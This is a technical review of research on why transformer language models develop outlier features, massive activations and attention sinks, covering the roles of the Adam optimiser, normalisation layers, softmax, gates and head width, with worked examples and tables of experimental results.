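In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) estimated how much a large feature would add to each coordinate of the residual stream. In a stream with *d* coordinates, a feature that points in a random direction adds roughly 1/√*d* of its length to each. Their model had 1,280 coordinates, so a feature of length 100 would typically add about 3 to each. A feature is extremely unlikely to have nearly all its length in one coordinate unless the model or its training treats the axes differently from other directions.

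LayerNorm treats the coordinate axes as special. It subtracts the average over the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, and *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) points out that neither step is compatible with an arbitrary rotation. RMSNorm, which many newer models use, skips the subtraction but usually keeps the separate scales. Researchers can remove this preference for the axes by using RMSNorm with a single scale for the whole vector, since a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. The other main suspected cause of coordinate-aligned outliers is the Adam optimiser.

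### One step of Adam on two sets of axes

If two parameters have the gradient (3, 4), rotating the axes can turn it into (5, 0). SGD's step is proportional to the gradient, so it makes the same move in both cases. Adam instead divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. On the first step, each average contains only one gradient, so after bias correction this ratio is 1 for a positive gradient of any size. With a learning rate of 0.01, the steps are as follows.

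| Optimiser | Step on the original axes | Step on the rotated axes | The second step, rotated back |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (−0.03, −0.04) | (−0.05, 0) | (−0.03, −0.04) |
| Adam | (−0.01, −0.01) | (−0.01, 0) | (−0.006, −0.008) |

Both Adam runs started from the same model, but their models differ after one step. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) traces the difference to Adam's squaring of each gradient entry, because squaring and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. If Adam used one average of squared gradients for all entries, it would multiply the whole step by a single number, and the two runs would agree.

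Adam's dependence on the choice of coordinates also appears inside transformers. An attention head's scores depend only on the product of two weight matrices, so rotating both together doesn't change the model. Singh trained copies that differed only by such rotations. The copies remained equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products were 56% apart by a standard measure of distance between matrices. In a much simpler setting, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, found that even a small rotation of the data could make Adam learn a straight boundary between two classes instead of the better, curved one it learned without the rotation.

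Adam doesn't favour any particular coordinate, though. Singh notes that swapping two coordinates, or reversing the sign of one, makes no difference to Adam. Something else, such as the random starting weights, must therefore explain why coordinate 308 becomes an outlier rather than another. This fits Kovaleva and colleagues' observation that two published versions of BERT-base have outliers at different coordinates. It also fits the training records in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), where large activations in models with 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters moved between coordinates early in training and later settled in a few fixed ones.

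The symmetry argument shows that Adam can produce outliers on the axes, but not that it will. In the example above, Adam's first step on the original axes was the same size for both parameters, which doesn't seem likely to make one coordinate much larger than the other. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether Adam causes outliers.

### Two measures called kurtosis

Most of these experiments measure outliers with kurtosis, a statistic that is large when a few values lie far from the rest. But different teams apply it to different sets of numbers. Elhage and colleagues take the *d* coordinates of one token's vector, with average μ, and compute

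$$\kappa_{\text{token}} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2\right)^2},$$

then average the result over many tokens. If every feature points in a random direction, the coordinates look like draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. Some papers subtract the 3 and report "excess kurtosis", so that the Gaussian value is 0.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, first compute the typical size of each coordinate over all tokens, sⱼ, which is the square root of its average squared value. They then compare these sizes:

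$$\kappa_{\text{coord}} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}.$$

This score is 1 if all coordinates have the same typical size and approaches *d* if one coordinate is far larger than the rest. An example with 1,000 tokens shows how the measures differ. Each token has 1,000 coordinates whose ordinary values follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

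| Large values | Per-token kurtosis | Kurtosis of coordinates' typical sizes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| 30 in the same coordinate at every token | 225 | 225 |
| 30 in a different coordinate at each token | 225 | 1 |
| 1,000 in one coordinate at the first token only | 4 | 250 |

Only the second row describes an outlier feature. In the third row, the axes are special but no coordinate is consistently large. This could happen if many rare features each had their own coordinate. The per-token score can't distinguish the second row from the third. The fourth row describes a massive activation, which looks just like an outlier feature on He and colleagues' measure.

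### From 12 million to 200 million parameters

In the smallest test, researchers trained a 12M-parameter model on synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum, which steps along a running average of past gradients. Excess per-token kurtosis passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. Both runs reached the same loss, so the lack of outliers with SGD isn't a sign that the model had learned less. However, the SGD run needed about 16 times as many steps. If that ratio held at larger scale, an SGD version of Pythia 1.4B would take about 114,000 GPU-hours, which makes the test hard to repeat there.

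Elhage and colleagues had earlier studied 200M-parameter models, which are within the mid-scale range. They left the optimiser unchanged and tried to rule out every other explanation for the outliers. In a typical layer of their ordinary model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded an absolute value of 6 at least once in about 131,000 tokens. They then trained a model with single-scale RMSNorm in place of LayerNorm. It performed just as well, and its kurtosis was as high or slightly higher, so LayerNorm's dependence on the coordinate axes wasn't necessary for the outliers.

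Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Small numbers lose digits when added to much larger ones, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. If it did, rotating the trained model should have raised its loss. The team applied a random rotation, and the loss changed by much less than it varies between random seeds.

Finally, they trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In the first, one shared rotation separated the axes of the residual stream from the axes in which the layers computed. In the second, every read and every write had its own rotation, so no two layers used the same axes. Both models ended with essentially the same loss as the ordinary one.

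| Rotation during training | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis on the layers' own axes |
|---|---|---|
| None | High | High (the same axes) |
| One shared by all layers | About 3 | High |
| A separate one for each read and write | About 3 | Slightly raised, mainly in early layers |

The outliers followed the axes of the layers' weights, which are the axes along which Adam scales its updates. One layer alone had little effect (last row). Large outliers formed only when many layers could build up the same coordinate, which may be relevant to the shared coordinates that Dettmers and colleagues saw in every layer at 6.7B parameters.

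This retraining test, with matched loss, is strong evidence that outliers align with the axes because of training rather than what the task requires. The evidence that Adam is responsible is weaker because it rests on elimination. Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, as the strongest remaining operation that depends on the axes, and allowed that an unidentified mechanism might also be involved.

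### Normalisation from 130M to 7B

He and colleagues covered a wider range of sizes. In models of about 130M parameters trained with AdamW, outliers appeared with every type and placement of normalisation they tried. The version with no learned scales had the highest kurtosis. This agrees with the result at 200M.

Removing the normalisation layers altogether did help. Transformers train badly with that change alone, so the modified block also multiplies each layer's output by a small factor before adding it to the residual stream, and limits the size of attention scores by normalising the two vectors that each score compares. This block matched the perplexity of the standard one at 100M, 320M and 1.2B parameters, and its kurtosis stayed low.

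The team tested whether that would last in two longer or larger runs. At 1.2B parameters and 90 billion tokens, kurtosis was at least ten times lower in the modified model than in the standard one throughout training. At 7B, above the supposed threshold, the standard model's kurtosis, averaged over layers, passed 600, while the modified model's peaked below 10 at the same loss. The 7B run lasted only 6 billion tokens, less than one per parameter, so it can't show what happens late in training. But both versions used AdamW, so the result does show that Adam isn't enough to cause large outliers.

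Why would normalisation matter if its learned scales don't? He and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on how similar the tokens' vectors are to one another. If we rescale the activations so that their average squared value is 1, their result amounts to

$$\frac{\kappa_{\text{coord}}}{d} + C = S .$$

S is the average of (*x*·*y*/*d*)² over all pairs of tokens, where *x* and *y* are the two tokens' vectors. It is close to 0 if the vectors point in unrelated directions and equals 1 if they are all identical. C measures how strongly different coordinates vary together and is never negative, so kurtosis can't exceed *d* × S. With 1,000 coordinates, kurtosis can be at most 10 if S is 0.01 and at most 640 if S is 0.64.

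In the standard 1.2B model, the layer whose kurtosis peaked above 1,000 also had the most similar vectors; their average similarity peaked above 0.8. Kurtosis and similarity rose and fell together during training. Multiplying the layers' outputs by a small factor reduced both.

Similar vectors allow outliers but don't guarantee them. If every token had the vector (1, 1, …, 1), S would be 1 but kurtosis would be only 1, with C making up the difference. If every token had the vector (√*d*, 0, …, 0), S would still be 1 but kurtosis would be *d*. A rotation turns the first case into the second. The architecture may therefore create a large direction shared by most tokens, while the optimiser determines whether that direction lies along a coordinate. He and colleagues report that the link between similarity and kurtosis depends on whether the optimiser scales each parameter separately, which supports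 this reading.

### A fix that stopped being free at 7B

Raising the constant ε in Adam's update weakens the per-parameter scaling without replacing the optimiser. Suppose one parameter's gradient stays near 0.001 and another's near 0.000001. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, Adam moves both by about the full learning rate. With an ε of 10⁻⁵, it still moves the first by 99% of the learning rate but the second by only 9%. A larger ε brings Adam closer to SGD for parameters with small gradients.

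At 130M, He and colleagues found that raising ε reduced outliers without slowing learning. The effect on outliers persisted across the mid-scale range. At 7B, raising ε brought peak kurtosis from above 600 in the standard model to below 10, but the model learned much more slowly. They don't explain the difference. Gradients for individual parameters may be smaller in the larger model, in which case the same ε would suppress more of the updates.

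This is the closest thing to a test of Adam's scaling at 7B, but the slower learning weakens the evidence. Kurtosis changes during training, so a model that has learned less may have fewer outliers for that reason alone.

Lowering the learning rate also reduced outliers at small scale, in some cases with no drawback. He and colleagues broke down the change in kurtosis at each training step and found that kurtosis grew mainly because of terms that depend on the square and higher powers of the learning rate. These terms shrink quickly as the learning rate falls.

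### Running Adam on other axes

A cleaner test keeps Adam's scaling and changes only the axes. He and colleagues also tried SOAP, an optimiser that does this by calculating new axes from the gradients, applying AdamW on those axes and rotating the step back. In 125M models with the OPT design, SOAP had a much larger effect than raising ε. The perplexities below were measured before and after rounding to 8 bits.

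| Block | Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard | AdamW, larger ε | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| Standard | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Modified | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Modified | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

Changing either the optimiser or the block removed most of the outliers, and changing both removed nearly all of them. The models trained with SOAP were also slightly better before rounding, so they didn't avoid outliers by learning less. But He and colleagues tested rotated optimisers only at about this size. Their results at 1.2B and 7B are about the block and ε.

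In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) used rotated Adam to train models of up to 1.4B parameters. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, draws a random rotation for each group of parameters at the start and keeps it throughout training. They also replaced the softmax in attention with softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator so that a head's attention weights can sum to less than one. All their main models used single-scale RMSNorm.

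| GPT-2 design | Kurtosis, Adam and softmax | Kurtosis, OrthoAdam and softmax-1 | Largest value, Adam and softmax | Largest value, OrthoAdam and softmax-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 78 | 7 | 267 | 88 |
| 130M | 142 | 7 | 1,015 | 262 |
| 350M | 162 | 3 | 3,801 | 333 |
| 1.4B | 352 | 3 | 7,051 | 132 |

These figures are per token, averaged over layers, and exclude the first token. Perplexity was nearly the same with either combination at every size. With Adam, kurtosis rose with size, but the highest possible kurtosis also rises with a model's width, so part of that increase may come from the measure. The largest values have no such limit and grew about 26-fold. The team also trained the models for different numbers of steps, so size isn't the only possible reason for these increases.

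At 350M and 1.4B, Kaul and colleagues changed the optimiser and the softmax together, so those results don't show the optimiser's effect on its own. They tested the two separately only at 60M and 130M. In the 130M GPT-2 model, OrthoAdam alone cut kurtosis from 142 to 20, whereas softmax-1 alone left it at 144, so most of the effect in that model came from the optimiser. In a 130M model with the Llama-2 design, however, kurtosis stayed at 170 with OrthoAdam alone and fell to 7 only when the team also added softmax-1. The claim that Adam is the main cause is therefore too simple for that model, whose design is closer than GPT-2's to those of current language models.

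Another set of 130M models, trained for fewer steps with softmax-1, shows how the optimiser interacts with normalisation.

| Normalisation | Adam | OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 245 | 188 |
| RMSNorm with a scale for each coordinate | 230 | 381 |
| RMSNorm with a single scale | 140 | 3 |

Neither change was enough without the other. With single-scale normalisation, kurtosis under Adam was still 140, in line with what Elhage and colleagues had found. Rotating Adam's axes was also ineffective when the normalisation layers had a separate scale for each coordinate. When the team combined SGD with single-scale normalisation and trained eight times as long, the result was similar to OrthoAdam's. SGD with momentum gave a kurtosis of 5 and slightly better perplexity than Adam.

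The last table seems to conflict with He and colleagues, who found low kurtosis using SOAP with ordinary LayerNorm. The two teams measured kurtosis differently, and SOAP derives its axes from the gradients while OrthoAdam uses random ones. Nobody appears to have compared the two optimisers in the same model.

### Muon at 1.4B and a trillion tokens

Muon is a newer optimiser that avoids Adam's coordinate axes in a different way. A gradient matrix stretches vectors by various amounts along its own perpendicular directions, and Muon replaces all those amounts with 1. Stretches of 10 and 0.1, for example, both become 1. Adam also evens out update sizes, but parameter by parameter, whereas Muon does it along directions that rotate with the gradient.

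For *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six versions of a 1.4B Llama-type model on 100 billion tokens. Several versions still used Adam for the embeddings (the lookup tables for tokens) because Muon is slow on such large matrices. Some also had an extra learned matrix next to the embeddings to mix their coordinates.

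| Optimiser | Normalisation | Extra embedding matrix | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Separate scales | No | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Separate scales | No | 1,575 |
| Muon throughout | Separate scales | No | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Separate scales | Yes | 703 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Single scale | No | 67 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Single scale | Yes | 0.04 |

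Replacing Adam everywhere except in the embeddings made little difference to kurtosis. Kurtosis can't go much above the model's width, about 2,000 coordinates here, so scores near that limit change little even when the outliers shrink considerably. Still, the second row shows that training one component with Adam was enough to leave severe outliers in a network otherwise trained with Muon. Park and colleagues suggest that outliers that form anywhere in the network spread through the rest of it.

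The full combination kept kurtosis near zero in a much longer run of a trillion tokens, and training took only 2% longer than with Adam. After rounding to 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam on the same number of tokens. These are the strongest retraining results on this question in the middle of the mid-scale range. However, the experiments did not include 3B or 7B models, and the trillion-token comparison changed all three ingredients at once.

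Not all the evidence on Muon-like optimisers fits the rotation argument. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models from 50M to 1.5B parameters, tuning the learning rate separately for each optimiser, and measured the ratio of the largest value in a token's vector to the median one. In their 760M models, Muon had the lowest ratio, as the rotation argument predicts, but Shampoo had the highest, above AdamW. The Shampoo result does not fit because Singh puts Shampoo, from which SOAP takes its axes, in the same class as SGD and Muon, whose steps rotate with the axes.

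Vlassis and colleagues used models whose normalisation had a scale for each coordinate, which was enough to bring outliers back in the experiments of Kaul and colleagues. They also measured the ratio at the end of the network. Earlier work by He and colleagues had found that kurtosis there was similar with and without normalisation layers, and that the most extreme outliers were usually in earlier layers. The Shampoo result may therefore be weak evidence about the middle of the network, but it does show that an optimiser without preferred axes does not always produce smaller outliers. A higher learning rate increased the ratio with every optimiser, as it had increased kurtosis in the smaller experiments.

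Vlassis and colleagues also found that the ratio didn't predict how well a model kept its accuracy when rounded to 4 bits. The Shampoo models did best at most sizes despite their large outliers. At 1.5B parameters, Muon's average accuracy fell to 47.8%, while Shampoo's was 63.9% and AdamW's 62.5%. Good accuracy after rounding is therefore poor evidence that a change of optimiser has removed outliers.

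### Adam and normalisation as joint causes

He et al. attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between normalisation layers and optimisers that scale each parameter separately. The later experiments support this, but normalisation seems to matter in two ways. When normalisation layers have a separate scale for each coordinate, they give the architecture its own preferred axes, which can undo the benefit of changing the optimiser. Layers without those scales still allow outliers when Adam supplies the preferred axes, possibly by making the tokens' vectors more alike.

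The evidence that the optimiser and the normalisation jointly cause outliers is strongest at 130M parameters, where Kaul and colleagues tested them separately and together. At 1.4B, Park and colleagues did not train a model with Adam and single-scale normalisation, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 1,575 to 67 depended on using Muon in most of the network. Replacing Muon with rotated Adam would also help isolate the effect of the optimiser's axes, because Muon differs from Adam in other ways too. At 7B, no published experiment appears to have compared Adam with a rotated optimiser while measuring outlier features.

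Some researchers attribute the outliers to causes other than the optimiser. Dong and colleagues point to the softmax in attention and to gated MLPs, which multiply two functions of the same input and so amplify large values. The failure of OrthoAdam alone in the Llama-2 design is consistent with a role for softmax. *TWEO* (Liang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the outliers to certain weight matrices lining up during training. When the next matrix responds strongly to the direction that one matrix stretches most, their effects multiply. For one extreme value in an image model, the three factors were about 18.2, 9.2 and 5.6, and their product of 938 is close to the actual value of 880. This explains how a trained network computes such a large number, but not why its matrices line up, and Adam could be part of the reason.

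Liang and colleagues also argue that the training data isn't the root cause of the outliers. They fed random noise into a trained Qwen model with 0.5B parameters and still got values above 1,000, whereas real text in an untrained copy gave values below 10. So the trained weights produce the outliers, whatever the input. But those weights were trained on real text, so word frequencies may still have helped to shape them, as Puccetti and colleagues proposed.

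To prevent outliers, they added a penalty to the loss that grows with the fourth power of each activation, so an activation ten times as large incurs 10,000 times the penalty. With the penalty, the largest activation during training stayed at or below 20 in GPT-2 models from 124M to 7B parameters. Without it, the largest activation at 1.6B was about 33,000, and perplexity was 13.8 rather than 12.4. Because the penalty acts directly on large activations, the experiment can't identify what causes them. It does show that language models of this size can work without extreme outliers, as Elhage and colleagues had concluded at 200M.

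Changing the optimiser after outliers have formed may not remove them. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an AdamW-pretrained image model with Muon, and its large activations hardly shrank. Muon's steps don't favour the coordinate axes, but they also don't move existing outliers away from those axes. If language models behave the same way, outliers would persist after a late switch from Adam even if Adam had created them, so testing the optimiser's role requires training models from scratch.

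## Attention sinks and heads that switch off

Massive activations are usually far more extreme than outlier features but appear at only a few tokens, typically the first one and sometimes an early full stop. Whether a token produces one depends much more on its position than on its meaning. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put each of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 tokens at the start of a text, and 31,887 of them produced a massive activation there but rarely did so at later positions.

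Tokens with massive activations are usually attention sinks too, which means that many heads give them most of their attention regardless of what the tokens mean. Heads do this even with the first token of a text, which seldom helps to predict much later ones. One explanation, from a toy model, is that a head attends to the first token when the head has nothing useful to add.

### A head that copies after three characters

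In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), Guo, Pai and colleagues produced attention sinks in transformers with one to three layers. Their task, Bigram-Backcopy, uses 64 characters and a special token that starts each sequence. After most characters, a program picks the next one at random, weighted by how often each one follows the current character in Shakespeare. After the triggers "t", "e" and space, it repeats the character before the trigger, so "h" always follows "he".

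The one-layer model has a single attention head and an MLP. The MLP uses only the current character, which is enough for the random steps. Copying needs information from the previous position, which only the head can supply. Guo and colleagues confirmed this by setting each part's output to zero. Without the MLP, the model could still copy, but its other predictions were close to chance. Removing the head made copying fail and did not affect the other predictions.

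After a character that isn't a trigger, the MLP's prediction is already right, and almost anything the head adds makes it worse. But softmax weights must sum to one, so the head has to attend to something. It adds a blend of value vectors to the residual stream, and a learned matrix computes each value vector from a token's vector. Ordinary characters need informative value vectors, because the head must copy them after triggers. The start token has nothing to copy, so its value vector can shrink without making predictions worse. The trained head attends to the previous character after a trigger and mostly to the start token otherwise. Guo and colleagues call the head active in the first case and dormant in the second.

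### How high attention and small value vectors reinforce each other

Suppose that, at a non-trigger character, the start token has an attention score of α and each of the *n* other characters has a score of 0. The start token's share of the attention is then

$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+n},$$

and the rest falls on ordinary characters, whose value vectors disturb the prediction. With *n* = 20, the shares are as follows.

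| Score α | Attention on the start token | Attention on ordinary characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| 3 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 6 | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

As long as the start token's value vector is harmless, training keeps raising α. For large α, the disturbance shrinks in proportion to e^(−α). The extra loss grows with the square of the disturbance, so the push on α is proportional to e^(−2α):

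$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = c\,e^{-2\alpha} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha \approx \tfrac12\ln t + \text{constant}.$$

The score never stops growing, but it slows down. It gains about 1.15 between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and about the same amount over the next 90,000 steps.

High attention in turn shrinks the start token's value vector. Once that token receives nearly all the attention, its value vector enters the prediction almost undiluted, and training removes any part of it that favours one character over another. What remains adds the same amount to all 64 output scores, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. In the theory, the vector ends up at about an eighth (1/√64) of its starting length. With a smaller value vector, attending to the start token disturbs the prediction even less, so training pushes attention towards it further.

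The theory also allows solutions with no sink, in which the start token's value vector exactly cancels the disturbance from the other characters. Guo and colleagues note that trained networks still tend to end up with a large α. One likely reason is that the theory assumes the same mix of characters in every context, whereas in real sequences the mix varies and a single fixed vector can't cancel every resulting disturbance. The theory also only partly matched actual training. The score grew roughly as predicted between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but then sped up before levelling off at around step 100,000.

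Replacing softmax with ReLU lets a head set all its attention weights to zero. When Guo and colleagues made this change, the model reached the best possible loss on both parts of the task within 200 steps. The start token's score did not rise, and its value vector did not shrink.

### Massive activations need a third layer

In the toy model, massive activations appeared only in networks with at least three layers. The start token's residual-stream vector, measured after the first layer, grew steadily longer throughout training with Adam. With SGD, the attention sinks remained but the vector stayed at an ordinary length. With ReLU attention, neither sinks nor massive activations formed, even with Adam.

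Guo and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. A larger component in one particular direction of the start token's vector makes the token easier for later heads to single out. But a normalisation step rescales the vector before those heads receive it, so each further increase in length helps less. In their simplified model, the gradient falls with the cube of the length, so a vector ten times as long has a gradient about a thousandth as large. SGD's steps shrink with the gradient but Adam's don't, so the vector keeps growing under Adam.

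The toy therefore names softmax as the cause of sinks, and softmax and Adam together as the cause of massive activations.

### A head in Llama 2 that works on code

Guo and colleagues then looked for heads that switch on and off in Llama 2 7B. They found one in the middle of the network that attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text but to many different tokens on code from GitHub. When they set its output to zero, the loss rose considerably on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia. This supports the idea that a head contributes almost nothing when it attends almost entirely to the first token.

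They chose this head because the condition that activates it is easy to describe. A second head in the same layer was more active on Wikipedia text than on code, and a third was sometimes dormant and sometimes active, with no clear difference between the two. As an intervention test, the experiment also can't show that softmax or mutual reinforcement made the first head behave this way.

To study how sinks form, the team used public checkpoints of OLMo-7B, from early in training to step 449,000. They mainly tracked one layer's attention on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." Soon the first token and the first full stop received more than 90% of the attention between them, and they kept that share. The team found the same overall pattern in 128 short passages from Wikipedia.

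| Prediction for the sink token | Toy theory | Toy experiment | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score advantage grows with the logarithm of training time | Yes | Yes | Inconclusive |
| Its value vector shrinks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its residual-stream vector grows at a steady rate | Inconclusive | Yes | Yes |
| All other tokens give it nearly the same score | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The toy model's most distinctive prediction is logarithmic growth, because few theories would predict it, while many would predict a shrinking value vector. Guo and colleagues describe the growth in OLMo between steps 10,000 and 100,000 as approximately logarithmic. This evidence is inconclusive, because four checkpoints in that range are too few to rule out other curves that flatten over time. The near-identical scores are better evidence for the toy model, since nobody had reported them before.

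The toy also doesn't explain why the first position is special. In OLMo, which has no start token, whatever token comes first becomes a sink. But when Guo and colleagues removed the start token from the toy, the first character did not become a sink, and triggers and punctuation seemed to become sinks instead. Sun and colleagues suggest that the first token becomes a sink in larger models because it can attend only to itself. An attention layer therefore always transforms it in the same way, which can push it towards a direction that later layers amplify.

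### Attention whose weights need not sum to one

If softmax causes sinks, they should disappear in models whose attention weights don't have to sum to one. Sigmoid attention meets this condition because it turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so all of a head's weights can be close to zero. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that models of up to 1B parameters did not develop sinks when trained with sigmoid attention instead of softmax. This test changed the supposed cause directly, and the toy model's result held in the lower part of the mid-scale range.

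In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves that softmax makes sinks unavoidable on one kind of task. The model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token, when it reaches a trigger, and zero everywhere else. Ran-Milo based the task on real heads, including one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

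The proof for a one-layer model is by contradiction. Suppose the output must be within 0.001 of zero, but the head gives an ordinary token 10% of its attention when no trigger is present. That token's value vector then can't be much longer than 0.01. (Ran-Milo rules out cancellation between tokens by considering very short sequences.) If the head does this with a fixed probability, some pairs of tokens with clearly different content both have value vectors close to zero. But when one of them comes just before a trigger, the output has to reflect its content, and value vectors that small can't encode the difference. So as the permitted error falls to zero, the attention on ordinary tokens must also fall to zero, leaving only the start token to attend to.

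ReLU attention can solve the same task perfectly with no attention on the start token. The proof covers softmax and any other scheme in which the weights sum to at least some positive constant and adding a token never increases another token's weight.

For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees much less, only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more positions. That doesn't explain why sinks are so common in Llama 2 7B, which has 1,024 heads. Language models also don't need a head's output to be exactly zero. Ran-Milo's experiments went up to four layers with four heads each, on sequences of 16 tokens, and at least one head in the largest model had no sink.

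### An empty place to attend

Sinks may disappear without giving up softmax if a head has another way to contribute nothing. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, tested this by adding one learned number *b* per head to the softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

This works like an extra position with a score of *b* and a value vector of zero, so attention that goes there adds nothing to the output. With *b* fixed at 0, the formula is the softmax-1 that Kaul and colleagues used.

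Wang trained matched models with about 10 to 350 million parameters, using the same data in the same order and three seeds per version. The table compares models with and without the empty position. The figures are averages over all heads, and the value vector's length is measured relative to the value vectors of later tokens.

| Model | Attention on the first token | Length of its value vector | Attention on the empty position |
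|---|---|---|---|
| 124M, standard | 6.0% | 0.42 | – |
| 124M, with empty position | 0.5% | 0.99 | 31% |
| 350M, standard | 11% | 0.36 | – |
| 350M, with empty position | 0.7% | 1.01 | 53% |

The high attention and small value vector that occur together in the toy model both disappeared when heads could attend to an empty position. This strongly supports the toy model's explanation at the lower end of the mid-scale range, although the 124M measurements come from one seed. The share of attention on the empty position also rose with model size, from 12% at 10M parameters to more than half at 350M.

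The benefit to the loss did not grow in the same way. The empty position lowered the loss by 0.0185 at 10M but only 0.0052 at 124M. At 350M it lowered the loss by 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026 in the three seeds, a spread too wide to show a trend. Wang suggests that larger standard models get closer to a true off state by using the first token, so a built-in one helps them less.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is above the mid-scale range, has this kind of empty position. Wang found that the position receives 34% to 48% of the attention and that the first token's value vector has an ordinary length. The result of this signature test agrees with those from the smaller models, but there is no matching version of gpt-oss-20b without the empty position to compare it with.

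Wang also tried gates that multiply each value vector by a number between 0 and 1 computed from that vector alone, but the sink remained. In one version, the first token still received 7.1% of the attention at 124M and its value vector kept its full length, but the gate multiplied that vector by nearly 0. So a head can switch off in different ways, as long as the sink adds almost nothing to its output.

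These gates had a separate benefit because they can suppress value vectors that are mostly interference from features the head doesn't need. Superposition causes this interference. When Wang added such a gate to models that already had an empty position, loss fell by a further 0 to 0.004 at 10M and by almost 0.009 at 350M. A gate may therefore help small and larger models for different reasons.

### Gates in a 7B model

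The gate in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) acts on a head's output instead. Wang describes it as a sigmoid of the current token's representation that multiplies what the head is about to add to the residual stream. Closing the gate switches the head off. Qiu and colleagues reported that sinks disappeared, though they credited the gate's benefits to added non-linearity and sparsity.

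Sun and colleagues tested several such gates in an unusually large retraining study. They trained about 40 versions of a Llama-style 7B model from scratch, usually changing one setting at a time. They give the standard training budget as 100 billion tokens, but the 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens they list come to only 10 billion. For each version they report the largest activation and the share of heads with a sink. They count a head as having a sink if, on average, more than 30% of its attention goes to one position in the first half of a 64-token text.

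| Gate computed from | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current representation, one gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current representation, one gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current representation, one gate for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (a learned constant per head) | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
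| Position only | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Token's embedding only | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Gates that can respond to the context and act separately on each head or channel removed nearly all the sinks without raising perplexity. The gated models still use softmax, so at 7B, softmax leads to widespread sinks only when heads have no better way to switch off.

The last row points to a limit of the toy model. In Bigram-Backcopy, the current character alone determines whether the head should be active, so a gate that depends only on the token would be enough. In the 7B model, such a gate left most of the sinks in place. Whether a head switches off in that model seems to depend on the context, as with the Llama 2 head that is active on code.

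### Narrow heads have fewer sinks

Sun and colleagues also varied the width of each head, a factor absent from the toy model's explanation. They reasoned that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink token's key (the vector that determines how much attention a token attracts) separate from the other keys.

| Width per head | Number of heads | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
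|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| 32 | 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
| 128 | 32 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 8 | 512 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| 32 | 128 | 10.3 | 41.1% | 1,916 |
| 256 | 16 | 10.1 | 52.1% | 3,429 |

Cutting the head width from 128 to 8 removed most of the sinks, but with 32 heads it also left the model with a sixteenth of its attention capacity and a worse perplexity. The models in the last three rows avoid this loss of capacity by having more heads when the heads are narrower. The model with 512 narrow heads still had few sinks, but its perplexity was 10.7 rather than 10.1, and poor training alone can reduce the number of sinks. For example, a model with the standard heads and a quarter of the usual learning rate had a perplexity of 11.8, and only 18.6% of its heads had a sink.

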